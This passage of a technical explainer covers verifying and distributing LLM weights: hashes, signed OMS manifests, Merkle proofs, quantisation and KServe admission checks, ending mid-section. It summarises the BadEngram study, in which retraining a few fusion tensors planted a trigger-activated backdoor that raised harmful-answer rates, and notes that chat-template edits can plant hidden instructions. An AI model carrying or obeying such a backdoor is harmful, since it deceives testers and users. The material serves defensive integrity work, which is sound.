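# Verifying and Securely Distributing Model Weights Across Serving Clusters, Including Quantised Copies

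## What does it mean for served weights to match the approved release?

A large language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. To serve the model, a provider loads its weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), which process users' requests. One group of GPUs can handle only a limited number of requests at once, so a provider with many users runs many copies of the model on clusters of servers. Each copy passes through disks, networks and conversion software before reaching its GPUs, and something can go wrong at any of these steps.

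The approved release is the exact set of files that the provider has approved for deployment: the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes) and the chat template (which lays out a conversation as one text). A plain copy of a file matches if it has the same bytes. But GPUs rarely hold a plain copy, because serving software splits the weights, rearranges them and often rounds them to save memory. The bytes in the GPU therefore differ from those in the release even when nothing has gone wrong. Served weights match if they are identical to approved bytes or if they are what an approved transformation produces from approved bytes. Checking for identical bytes is easy, so most of the difficulty is in showing that the right transformation was run on the right input.

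A model with 70 billion weights (also called parameters), for example, takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, used this size for the largest model in a set of delivery tests. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is also this size, and PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* lists its weights as 30 numbered files of roughly 4.5 GB each, along with a few small configuration files.

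### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes data of almost any length and computes a short, fixed-length string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit (32-byte) digest whether the input is a one-word message or a 140 GB model. The *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, limits SHA-256 inputs to just under 2^64 bits, about sixteen million times the size of that model. NIST calls these functions secure because nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest, or two different inputs that produce the same one. Any change to the input will almost certainly change the digest.

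Comparing digests shows whether two sets of weights are identical, but not how much they differ. Changing one of the 1.12 trillion bits in the example produces a digest that looks unrelated to the original. So does rounding every weight to a lower precision, which providers do every day. A mismatch therefore doesn't show whether the weights were sabotaged or routinely converted.

If the expected digest is stored in a text file beside the model, an attacker who can replace the model can replace the digest too. Digital signatures address this problem. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signing software hashes the data and uses the signer's private key to compute a signature from the digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key could have made it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature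 gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. Both assurances depend on the private key staying secret. If somebody altered the file before it was signed, it will still verify.

A provider can cover 30 weight files with one signature by signing a manifest, which lists the release's files and the digest of each.

### From approval to the GPU

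The provider saves the trained model's weights as a checkpoint, a set of files often in the safetensors format. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes a file that begins with eight bytes giving the length of a header. The header lists each tensor (a block of numbers, such as a matrix) with its name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow. The library doesn't check the tensor values, which may even include "not a number" entries. The layout also has no field for a digest, so a file with altered weights and an intact header is still a valid safetensors file.

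At this point the provider has fixed bytes to hash and sign. But it signs a set of files, and the same weights can be stored in different files. For example, jsulz's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-bigtensor* merges all of the Llama model's weight files into one. The weights are the same, but none of the file digests from the original release can be used to check them.

The weights then go into storage, usually an object store (a service that holds files in named "buckets") or a model hub such as Hugging Face. The bytes should stay the same in storage and during download. In KServe, a platform for serving models on clusters managed by Kubernetes, a small program called the storage initializer downloads the files before the model server starts. Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, points out that this path generally uses a mutable reference (a name whose target can change) and doesn't check the downloaded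 bytes against anything.

Downloading 140 GB for every new server is slow, so many providers keep a local copy, or weight cache. In Kliukovkin's tests, a new copy of the server took 40.7 minutes to make its first prediction when it had to download the files again, and 11.7 seconds when the machine already held them. The disk was slow, at 125 MiB per second, and the 140 GB was a tiny model plus random filler, so loading a real model onto GPUs would add time to both figures. If the cache holds the original files, the bytes are unchanged, so the approved digests still apply.

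Quantisation changes a model's bytes by storing each weight with fewer bits. Suppose four weights are 0.82, −0.31, 0.047 and 0.045, and the new format allows whole numbers from −127 to 127. The software divides the largest weight by 127 to get a scale of about 0.00646, then divides every weight by that scale and rounds, which gives 127, −48, 7 and 7. Multiplying by the scale again turns both sevens into 0.0452, so the difference between 0.047 and 0.045 is lost. A verifier therefore cannot recover the approved weights from the quantised copy and hash those instead.

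Real formats use the same idea with different details. The open-source serving engine vLLM can convert weights to 8-bit floating point (FP8) with either one scale per tensor or one per 128-by-128 block of weights, according to its *Online Quantization* documentation. The two settings generally produce different bytes from the same weights. Both shrink the model by about half. NM Testing's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-FP8-dynamic*, an FP8 version of Llama, has 15 weight files totalling about 73 GB.

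When a provider makes quantised copies in advance, they are new files with new digests. For this reason, Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, calls for the producer to sign each quantised model separately. But a server can also quantise the weights as it starts. AMD's *Online quantization guide* describes this process for its ATOM engine, which converts the weights in memory just after loading them and leaves the source files on disk unchanged. An auditor who hashes those files will find that they match the approved release, but will not detect the conversion.

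A 140 GB model is too big for most single GPUs, so the software also splits it. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large matrix, or about 17.5 GB each across eight GPUs. The word "shard" can mean either such a slice or one file of a split checkpoint, and the slices rarely match the files. According to AWS's *Checkpoint Loading Framework Capability*, which describes loading for Amazon's own AI chips, each process reads only its portion of each tensor from disk, then pads it or fuses it with others before sending it to the device. AWS splits some matrices along their output dimension and others along their input dimension, and copies a few small tensors whole to every device. Splitting preserves the values of the weights but not the files that stored them.

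The last step, loading, involves more rearrangement than one might expect. Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, list seven operations between a tensor's arrival and its final place in GPU memory:

1. Fuse it with related tensors, such as the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer.
2. Transpose or reshape it.
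3. Select the part that this worker needs.
4. Slice that part for tensor parallelism.
5. Copy the slice into a staging buffer.
6. Quantise it if required, and pad or rearrange it for the GPU's routines.
7. Copy the result into GPU memory.

Here the engine slices the weights before quantising them, and the order can affect the result. AMD's example is MXFP4, a 4-bit format with one scale for every 32 weights along the input dimension. For layers that the engine splits along that dimension, quantising each slice separately would give different scales from quantising the whole matrix. ATOM therefore gathers the matrix on one GPU, quantises it and splits it again. So "the approved weights in MXFP4" isn't enough to determine which bytes a GPU should hold. The recipe must also specify the order of operations, and perhaps the number of GPUs.

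vLLM calls the finished layout "kernel format", a kernel being a routine that runs on the GPU. Some of these derived weights find their way back to disk. vLLM's *Save Sharded State* is an example script that saves each worker's loaded weights, quantised if the user wishes, and vLLM has a loader that lets each worker read back only its own shard. This makes the next start faster. It also fills the weight cache with files that appear nowhere in the approved release, so the digest of an approved file can't vouch for them.

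### One root digest for many shards

Even when the bytes stay the same, file digests are awkward for a GPU process that reads an eighth of the model, because software has to read a whole file to check its digest. A Merkle tree, a tree of digests with a single root digest at the top, lets software check one piece at a time.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give a precise definition, written for public logs of website certificates but usable for any data. Suppose the model consists of four shards, A, B, C and D. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings of bytes. The software first hashes each shard, with a zero byte in front:

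a = H(0 ‖ A), b = H(0 ‖ B), c = H(0 ‖ C), d = H(0 ‖ D)

It then hashes the digests in pairs, with a one byte in front, and hashes the two results together:

p = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b), q = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d), root = H(1 ‖ p ‖ q)

The leading zero or one distinguishes shards from inner digests, so an attacker can't pass off a pair of digests as a shard. The provider signs only the root.

If someone changes one weight in shard C, its digest c changes, and so do q and the root. The root then no longer matches the signed one. Comparing the two trees from the top down identifies C as the changed shard, because p matches, q doesn't, and below q only c differs.

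A server that holds shard C alone can check it without the other three. It needs the digests d and p, which Laurie and colleagues call an inclusion proof. The server hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get q, combines p with q to get the root, and compares that root with the signed one. The proof here is 64 bytes, and it grows slowly with the number of pieces. If the provider cuts the 140 GB into 35,000 blocks of 4 MB, a proof needs at most 16 digests, or 512 bytes.

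Under tensor parallelism, a process may need only one eighth of every row in a matrix. Safetensors files store matrices row by row, so that slice has some data in nearly every block of the matrix. To verify those blocks, the process must read them in full, including the seven eighths it will discard. The tree covers only the bytes its maker hashed, so if the loader fuses or quantises the weights, the result needs its own tree.

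### Who or what could change the weights

When Google introduced a library for signing models in April 2025, it described how someone might tamper with a model: make small changes to the weights that control its behaviour, add a backdoor that responds only to particular inputs, or exploit the file format to run code. Such tampering could happen at points along the path described above.

An attacker who has broken into the storage bucket can replace any file in it, along with any unsigned digest stored beside it. An attacker who can redirect a reference doesn't need to change the stored files. For example, they can point the "main" version of a model on a hub at different weights, and a server that requests "main" will fetch the wrong model. An attacker on the network can substitute files in transit. A signed manifest lets the server detect a replaced or altered file in all three cases, provided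 the server checks the manifest and trusts the right key. It doesn't prevent a rollback attack, in which the attacker supplies an older release with a valid signature.

Tampering by insiders is harder to detect because it may happen before the model is signed. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. It recommends signing the model as early as possible and adding another signed statement at publication. Neither measure stops an insider who can use the private key to sign a tampered model.

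A malicious quantiser, whether a person or a compromised tool, can hide changes more easily than anyone else on the path, because everybody expects the quantised copy to have a different digest from the original. If the quantiser signs the output, the signature proves who made it, but not that the approved weights went in or that they were only rounded. One direct check is re-derivation, which means making the quantised copy again from the approved weights and comparing the two copies bit for bit. This works only if the conversion gives exactly the same output each time.

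Whether served weights still match the approved release also depends on what else runs on the machine. In the KServe design, Kliukovkin assumes that the server and every other container in its pod (a group of programs that Kubernetes runs together) are trustworthy, because they share the disk volume that holds the verified files. The design doesn't address the separate danger of another customer's program on the same GPU, which could in principle alter weights after loading.

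A failing disk or a faulty transfer can also alter a file without an attacker. Digests catch accidental changes just as well as deliberate ones, and for many providers, catching accidents may be the more frequent use.

Several of these dangers arise from the check-to-use gap, the time between verifying data and using it, during which the data can change. Kliukovkin's proposed check runs once, when the pod starts. Afterwards, another container in the pod, or an operator with permission to run commands there, could modify the files. Mounting the volume read-only for the model server reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, as other containers may still have write access. Restarts lengthen the gap, because if only the model server crashes and restarts, Kubernetes doesn't run the initializer again, and the server loads the old files without a fresh check. The Coalition for Secure AI sensibly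 recommends verifying right after download and, ideally, again just before loading from disk into memory. However, a server may then keep the weights in GPU memory for days, and the second check doesn't cover that time.

### Integrity, confidentiality and safety

Matching the approved release is a matter of integrity (whether these are the right weights), which is separate from confidentiality (who can read them). Openly published weights don't need confidentiality, but anyone serving them still wants the genuine ones. Encryption alone doesn't show that a file is the approved one, because an attacker who obtains the encryption key can encrypt a different model. KServe already supports decrypting models inside protected hardware, and Kliukovkin presents the integrity check as the missing counterpart on the same code path.

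Integrity also doesn't guarantee that the approved model is any good. The Coalition for Secure AI says explicitly that a signature doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If poisoned training data gave the model a backdoor before approval, every faithful copy has the backdoor and still passes every integrity check. Google's claims for signing similarly assume that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Integrity does give safety work a fixed model to evaluate. A provider can use test results for the approved release to learn about the model its users are talking to only if the two are the same model, or if it has also tested the quantised copy.

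The table follows the 140 GB model along its path. "Same" means that an approved file digest still applies.

| Step | Bytes | Possible change | Kind of check that could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint files and approval | Fixed at signing | An insider alters the weights between training and signing | Comparison with a digest signed at the end of training |
| Storage | Same | Replacement in a compromised bucket; disk corruption | File digests against a signed manifest |
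| Download | Same | Redirected reference; interception; transfer errors | Digests of the arriving bytes against the signed manifest |
| Local cache of original files | Same | Overwriting by another container or an operator; disk corruption | Fresh digests just before loading |
| Quantisation | Transformed | Tampering during conversion; wrong settings | Re-derivation from the approved weights |
| Splitting across GPUs | Values kept, layout changed | Wrong or outdated slice; shards from different releases | Merkle proofs for the source blocks; expected digests for each GPU's slice |
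| Loading and GPU memory | Transformed | Loader faults; memory errors; interference from another tenant | Comparison of GPU memory with a reference from a verified load |

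## How does a signed manifest cover a whole model?

The Llama 3.3 70B release has 30 large weight files and several small supporting files, such as the configuration and the tokenizer. A provider could sign each file separately, as Linux distributions do with software packages. But users can then mix signed files that were never meant to go together, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). For example, a server could load last month's tokenizer with this month's weights, and every signature would still verify.

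The provider could instead pack everything into one archive and sign that, as publishers of operating-system disc images do. But a server that needs only part of the model would then have to download and hash the whole archive, and changing one line of the configuration would mean sending out all 140 GB again.

A signed manifest avoids both problems. The signature covers the whole list of files, which binds them together as a set, and each file still has its own digest. If the provider edits the configuration, it needs to compute one new digest and sign the manifest again, but it doesn't need to replace the weight files.

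The best-developed format for signing a whole model is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that sits beside the model, so the model doesn't have to be altered or repackaged. One signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The reference software is a Python library and command-line tool from Sigstore, an open-source project that also runs public signing services.

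### Four layers

An OMS signature file has four nested layers. The innermost is the manifest, which lists each file's path within the model directory and its digest. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation, the library hashes whole files with SHA-256 by default. The signer can instead hash 1 GB pieces of files in parallel, which is faster for large files but makes the manifest longer. For the Llama release, whose files are about 4.5 GB each, the manifest would have roughly 150 entries for the weights instead of 30. Hashing is normally the slowest part of both signing and verification because the software has to read the whole model.

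The next layer is an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard format for claims about how people made or handled software. A statement has a subject (the thing the claim is about) and a predicate (the claim). In July 2024 Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer who chairs the model-signing project, tried two ways of fitting a model into this format. *Add in-toto format for items with hash of hashes* (Maruseac, 2024) uses a single digest, computed from the digests of all the files, as the subject and puts the file list in the body of the statement. *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects* (Maruseac, 2024) makes every file a separate subject. Maruseac warned that the second design could give wrong results with a verifier that takes subjects one at a time. Such a verifier checks whether a given file's digest is in the list but not whether all the listed files are present, so it would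 accept a model with its configuration missing.

OMS now puts the file list in a custom predicate, according to Sigstore's *model_signing*, with one digest for the whole model as the subject. Here is a simplified manifest for an invented model, with made-up digests cut to four characters:

```
subject     toy-model                            9c41
hashing     whole files, SHA-256
ignored     .git, .gitattributes
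files       chat_template.jinja                  5e07
            config.json                          b2d8
            model-00001-of-00002.safetensors     71fa
            model-00002-of-00002.safetensors     e63c
            tokenizer.json                       08b9
```

If d1 to d5 are the five file digests, the subject's digest is H(d1 ‖ d2 ‖ d3 ‖ d4 ‖ d5). This is a flat version of the Merkle tree. Since the verifier has the whole list, it can check a single file without an inclusion proof. The subject's digest is mainly useful as a name that other documents can use to refer to the model.

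The third layer is an envelope in a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which holds the statement and its signature in one file. The signature also covers the envelope's label for the type of content, so an attacker can't pass the same bytes off as another kind of document.

The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds what a verifier needs to check the signature. This is the public key if the signer used an ordinary key, or the certificate chain if the signer used a certificate. The bundle has the same form for every signing method, including those that don't use Sigstore's own services.

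### Signing and checking, step by step

To sign the toy model, the tool hashes the five files, builds the statement, signs it and writes the result to a file such as model.sig. A server that receives the model and the signature file then does the following:

1. It checks the signature on the statement, and checks that the signer is the one it expects.
2. It reads the file list and the hashing settings out of the statement.
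3. It hashes the files on its own disk with the same settings.
4. It compares the two lists, and accepts the model only if every entry matches.

The operator has to tell the server in advance which signer to expect. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a tampered model with their own key and put the matching public key in the bundle, and the signature would still verify. For this reason, Sigstore provides no default signer.

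If an attacker changes one weight in the second weight file, the file's digest is no longer e63c, so step 4 fails. If the attacker also edits the manifest to show the new digest, the signature no longer matches the statement and step 1 fails.

A missing file also causes a failure in step 4. Red Hat demonstrated this by deleting config.json from a signed copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model, and the tool reported a signature mismatch. That message is a little misleading, because the signature on the statement is still valid and only the file lists differ. Version 1.1.0 gives more detail about the cause, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

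An added file also fails verification, because the list made from the disk has an entry that the signed list lacks. This matters if the serving software loads whatever it finds in the directory. An attacker who can't alter the approved chat template might add a second one under a name that the software prefers, or add weights in another format. Version 1.1.0 introduced an option to ignore unsigned files, which is convenient when other programs write logs or caches into the model directory but removes this protection.

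The Coalition for Secure AI describes verifying only some of the files in a manifest. A hub may offer the same weights in several file formats, and a server that uses only one can verify just the files in that format. This is more efficient, as the Coalition says, but the server must then make sure that its loader opens nothing outside the verified set.

By default the tool ignores files used by the version-control system git, and the signer can exclude other paths, such as a README. Newer versions record the exclusions inside the signed statement, so an attacker can't add to them without invalidating the signature. The tool also rejects symbolic links (entries that point to a file elsewhere) unless the operator allows them, because a link can lead outside the model directory to a place with looser permissions.

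The tool itself can fail. In version 1.0, the first stable release, a bug made the command-line scripts also report success after a failed verification and return the exit code for success. Any deployment pipeline that relied on that exit code would have accepted a tampered model. Sigstore fixed the bug in version 1.0.1. Operators can guard against such bugs by periodically testing the verifier with a deliberately damaged model.

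### Why the small files belong on the list

A signed manifest should include hashes of more than the weights. The weights make up nearly all of a release's bytes, but they don't determine a model's behaviour by themselves.

The tokenizer turns text into numbered tokens. If someone swaps the numbers for "not" and "now", a user who writes "do not delete the backup" in effect tells the model to delete it now. The configuration sets values such as the number of layers and how the model tracks word order, and a wrong value can degrade the output or stop the model from loading. An attacker who adds one sentence to the chat template can give the model a hidden instruction in every chat without changing any weights. Another 2026 paper from the team that published the BadEngram attack, described below, covers this kind of backdoor.

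Some models have a further component that a carelessly written manifest could leave out. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) targeted Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. About 51 billion of them form a lookup table. Short sequences of tokens select entries from the table, and a small set of "fusion" weights determines how strongly those entries influence the rest of the model. The attackers retrained only the fusion weights, which are six tensors with 32.8 million parameters, or 0.019% of the model.

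That was enough to plant a backdoor that testers would probably miss unless their prompts contained its secret trigger phrase. On 115 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, the altered model gave harmful answers 47.8% of the time with the trigger and 0.9% of the time without it. On 50 requests from AdvBench, a separately trained version gave harmful answers 64% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

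Fogel and colleagues also built a verifier similar to OMS. The producer signs a manifest with the digest of every checkpoint file and of any memory component that ships separately. Before loading, the verifier checks the signature, recomputes the digests and rejects any missing, extra or modified file. It accepted the clean Qwen checkpoint and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six altered tensors. The attack left the lookup table unchanged, so checking only the table would have missed it, as would checking everything except the table and its fusion weights.

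This was one test of one known attack, and it doesn't give a detection rate. A rate matters little here, because any change to a listed file changes its digest. The test is useful for showing which files the manifest must list. Fogel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse where providers distribute the lookup tables separately from the main weights. Operators tend to treat such tables as routine data, updating them often and restricting access to them less than to the main checkpoint. A manifest should therefore cover the table and tie it to the model version it was made for.

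### Whose signature is it?

OMS does not prescribe how a verifier establishes who holds the signing key. The simplest method uses a raw key: the provider generates a key pair, installs the public key on its servers and protects the private key. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.signing*, the library can also use a private key held in a hardware device, so the key need not be stored in a file that somebody could copy.

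With the second method, the provider uses a certificate, a document in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a named party. Servers store the authority's root certificate, so the provider can start using a new signing key without updating every server, although replacing keys across a fleet has other complications.

The third method, keyless signing, does use a key, but only briefly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for training pipelines. The signer, which can be a person or an automated job, first proves its identity by logging in through a service such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links this identity to a new public key and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signer signs the manifest, and the signature and certificate go into a public, append-only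 log. Finally, the tool stores the certificate and a proof of the log entry in the bundle.

A verifier can still check the signature years later, after the certificate has expired, because the log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. The verifier has to specify both the signer's identity and the login service. In a walkthrough by Li (2025), *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, verification of a signature made through GitHub fails if the user names Google as the provider, even though the email address is the same.

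An insider with access to the company's signing identity can still produce a valid signature, and the log only makes that signature visible. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them is therefore too strong. The documentation for Red Hat's version of the library, securesign's *Model Transparency*, recommends that signers watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. If nobody watches, the log will mostly help with the investigation afterwards.

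Many serving clusters have no internet access, which affects the choice of method:

| Method | What each server needs in advance | Can it verify offline? | If an attacker steals the private key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw key | The public key | Yes | They can sign models until every server stops trusting the key |
| Certificate | The authority's root certificate | Yes, though learning about revoked certificates may need a connection | They can sign until the certificate expires or the servers learn of its revocation |
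| Keyless | The expected identity and login service, plus the public keys of the Sigstore services | Yes, if the operator has saved those service keys locally | The key soon becomes useless; a stolen login is the greater danger |

For an isolated cluster, a raw key or a certificate is the easiest choice. Keyless signing can also work, but the signer has to reach the login service, the certificate authority and the log. A provider could sign outside the cluster and carry the bundle in with the model. The bundle already contains the certificate and the proof of the log entry, so the server needs only the signing service's public keys as well. securesign documents a configuration file that fixes these keys in advance. A provider could instead run a private Sigstore service inside the network, which also keeps its signing activity out of a public log, but this is a lot to maintain for a provider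 that signs a few releases a year with one well-guarded key.

### Who actually runs the check?

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes NGC as the first major model hub to offer this. NVIDIA signs each model with a private key just before publication, and customers verify the signature with NVIDIA's public certificate. The signature therefore cannot be used to detect changes made between the end of training and publication. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends an earlier signature to cover that period.

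A signature in a catalogue protects nobody until someone verifies it. NVIDIA also sells NIM, a line of ready-made containers that download a model and serve it. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a NIM container automatically compares the files it downloads with checksums, but it leaves the signature to the customer. The customer has to:

- find the 64-character identifier of the model profile that the container uses;
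- look up the matching catalogue version in a file inside the container;
- download that version of the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate;
- run the verification tool on the downloaded directory.

This procedure checks the signature against a second copy of the model, not the files that the container loads. The two copies should be the same, and the container's own checksums are some evidence that they are. To verify the loaded files directly, the customer would have to run the tool on them.

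The certificate is also a weak point. NVIDIA's instructions tell customers to download it from NGC's servers, so an attacker in control of those servers could supply a tampered model with a matching signature and certificate. Customers can reduce this risk by saving the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and using the saved copy from then on.

IBM signs models in its Granite family with the keyless method, using its own login service in place of Google's or GitHub's. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns of possible breaking changes. Here too the user runs the check, after making sure that git has downloaded the real weight files and that nobody has added, removed or modified anything in the directory. (Git may otherwise leave small placeholder files where the weights should be.)

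In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a proposal on the signing project's website, ralphbean writes that Hugging Face, where many people download open models, doesn't sign the files it receives. The project hopes to change that. The Coalition also wants hubs to verify signatures on upload and reject models with invalid signatures or unlisted files, but it concedes that these checks add little for customers who verify anyway, as they should.

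A company that serves its own model is both its producer and its customer, and it has to build the check into its own serving system. In KServe, for example, enforcement depends on the program that downloads the files.

### Should the signature cover other documents?

A provider may want to sign more than a list of files. The Coalition distinguishes claims about a model's integrity ("this model has this digest"), its origin ("we made this model from these inputs by this process") and its other properties, such as a test score. A claim about origin could link a quantised copy to its source. Supply-chain engineers call all these signed claims attestations, but they are unrelated to the hardware-signed statements of the same name.

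These claims often sit in the same directory as the model, which raises the question of whether the model's signature should cover them too. Ralph Bean, an engineer at Red Hat, asked this in issue 586 of the signing project, *OMS model signature and other attestations*.

The argument for signing every file in a model's directory is that somebody could otherwise delete one unnoticed. For example, a customer might want to know if the signed record of how the producer built the model has gone missing. A signature over the whole directory would reveal the loss.

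Bean argues against having the model's signature cover claims about the model, mainly because claims accumulate. A security team might scan the model a month after release, and a quality team might add test results later. Bean would like people to append such claims to a single file. If the model's signature covered that file, each new claim would change the file's digest and the model would fail verification, even though its weights were intact. A company that copies the model into its own registry might also want to discard some of the original claims, but it would then have to discard the producer's signature as well.

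For customers worried about deletion, ralphbean suggests refusing any model that lacks a required claim, such as a build record signed by a particular party. This works only for claims that the customer knows to ask for, so it wouldn't reveal that someone had removed an unfavourable test result the customer had never heard of. Despite this gap, Bean still seems to have the better case for a serving fleet, because operators would soon learn to ignore an integrity check that failed whenever a colleague filed a scan report.

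Proposals also differ on what the signed statement should contain. Maruseac and colleagues announced plans to add details such as training data sources and hardware, and the Coalition suggests that a model card (a document describing the model) could become a new field. Bean wants the statement to contain only the file list, with everything else in separate claims.

*Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, December 2025) proposed that the tool skip signature and claim files by default, with an option to include them. On April 8, 2026, Bean reported that the change was on hold until Maruseac proposed a more general way of handling exclusions. Until the project's developers decide, a provider can avoid the problem by storing claims outside the model directory.

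### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the signing key, or to the login behind it, approved this exact list of files. That person may have lied about the model or made a mistake. The Coalition treats each signature as a claim by a named party, so customers can stop trusting that party if the claim turns out to be false. This is sensible, but it protects customers only from later bad releases.

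An honest signer may also be compromised. The Coalition cites the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak, and offers short-lived certificates as a remedy. The example is odd because the intruders altered SolarWinds' software inside the company's own build system, and the company then signed the result in the normal way. It would have done the same with a short-lived certificate. Fogel and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their verifier can't detect a model that was malicious when its producer signed it, or an attack on the build pipeline or the signing system.

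A signature also doesn't close the check-to-use gap, since a file can still change between verification and loading. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures each time someone uses the model, which shortens the gap, but each check of a 140 GB model requires reading and hashing the whole model again.

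## Where on the download path should weights be checked?

A cluster can check a new server's weights against the signed manifest at admission, when it decides whether to accept the request to start the server and before any weights are downloaded, or on the data path, as the weights arrive on the machine that will serve them. An admission check is fast because it doesn't read the weights, and it can refuse an unapproved model before the model occupies a GPU. But it protects the server only if something ensures that the server then downloads the weights that were approved.

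### How a cluster starts a model server

Suppose a provider that uses KServe wants one more copy of its 140 GB model, and its KServe configuration gives the model's location as an address in Amazon's S3 object store. The new copy starts as follows:

1. KServe sends Kubernetes a request to create a pod.
2. Kubernetes passes the request to its admission controllers, which are programs that can change a request or refuse it. KServe has one of its own, which adds the storage initializer to the pod.
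3. The scheduler picks a machine, or node, with enough free GPUs.
4. On that node, an agent called the kubelet has the container runtime fetch the pod's container images (packaged programs). It then runs the storage initializer, which downloads the model.
5. If the initializer exits without an error, the kubelet starts the model server, which loads the files.

The initializer can download from the main cloud storage services, git repositories, ordinary web addresses and Hugging Face, according to KServe.

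An admission check happens in step 2, when the pod's description gives the location of the weights but nobody has fetched them yet. A data-path check happens in step 4, when the weights themselves are available.

### What an admission check can cover

Operators have long used admission checks for container images. An image's address can include its digest, and the container runtime then accepts only content that matches that digest. Kyverno, a policy tool for Kubernetes, finds the image addresses in each pod description and checks the signatures on those images, as Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* explains. If an address contains only a changeable tag, such as "latest", then by default Kyverno looks up the digest and adds it to the pod description, according to Kyverno's *Verify Images*. An attacker who later points the tag at a different image can't affect the pod.

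Both steps use the same digest. At admission, Kyverno checks that the right party signed the image that has this digest. Later, the runtime checks that the image it receives matches the digest. Neither step requires trusting the storage service, although both require trusting the node and its runtime.

Weights can get the same protection if the provider packages them as an image in the standard Open Container Initiative (OCI) format. Kubernetes can attach this image to a pod as a read-only "image volume". The feature was introduced in an early form in version 1.31 and became stable in 1.36, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024).

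In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) tested a Kyverno policy for image volumes on a cluster with no outside connection. The policy admitted a pod only if its model came from the cluster's own registry (a storage service for images), had a digest in its address, and carried both a signature from the operator's key and a signed bill of materials listing a permitted licence. Mikhalev submitted seven pods, and the policy admitted the one that met every rule and refused the other six, each for the rule it broke. One refused pod had an unsigned model, and another had a model signed with someone else's key. A third had a model signed with the correct key, but its bill of materials gave the licence as GPL version 3, and the site allows only Apache 2.0 and MIT.

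This is one engineer's test with planted faults, so it provides little evidence of how the policy would cope with a determined attacker. It does show that the tools now support this kind of check. *How OCI artifacts will drive future AI use cases* (August 2025), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, listed Sigstore signature checks for OCI artifacts as not yet fully supported. In July 2026, Kliukovkin wrote that admission tools still needed custom configuration to find the addresses of image volumes.

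### Four ways to deliver a model

Kliukovkin's study of KServe compares four delivery paths. For each path, it identifies which component fetches the weights and whether an admission check can guarantee that the bytes that arrive later are the ones that passed the check.

| Path | Form of address | What fetches the weights | Does the node keep a copy for later pods? | Can an admission check bind the bytes? |
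|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelcar | oci:// | Container runtime | Yes | Yes, if the address includes a digest |
| Image volume | oci+native:// | Container runtime | Yes | Yes, if the address includes a digest |
| Image pull by the initializer | oci+fetch:// | Storage initializer | No | No |
| Object storage or model hub | s3://, gs://, hf:// | Storage initializer | No | No |

A modelcar is an image that contains the model and runs as an extra container in the pod, where the model server can read the model files. In early versions, the server could start before the model was available. Since version 0.14, KServe has also run the modelcar as an init container, which must finish before the main containers start, so the node fetches the image first. Image volumes also let the server read model files from an image, but without the extra container.

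Packaging a model as an image allows an admission check, except on the oci+fetch path, which Kliukovkin designed for clusters too old for image volumes. On this path, the storage initializer downloads the image itself, and the image's address appears in the pod description only as an argument to the initializer, which Kyverno and similar tools don't check. The runtime plays no part in the download, so it can't enforce a digest either.

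Object storage has the same problem. An admission controller could download the 140 GB from the bucket and verify every file before approving the pod, but the initializer would download the model again a few minutes later. An attacker who controls the bucket can return the approved files the first time and altered ones the second time. Even without an attacker, somebody might upload a new version between the two downloads.

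The admission controller could also look up the correct digest and write it into the pod description. This is useful, but a program on the data path still has to compare that digest with the bytes that arrive. Requesting a particular stored version from the bucket prevents accidental updates, but the server then depends on the bucket to return the right version. For these two paths, the check belongs in the storage initializer, which handles every byte of the download and is part of KServe.

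### What the delivery paths cost

The paths that allow an admission check also keep a copy of the model on the node, so the choice of path affects speed as well as security. Kliukovkin measured three of the four paths, leaving out oci+fetch because KServe hadn't merged it.

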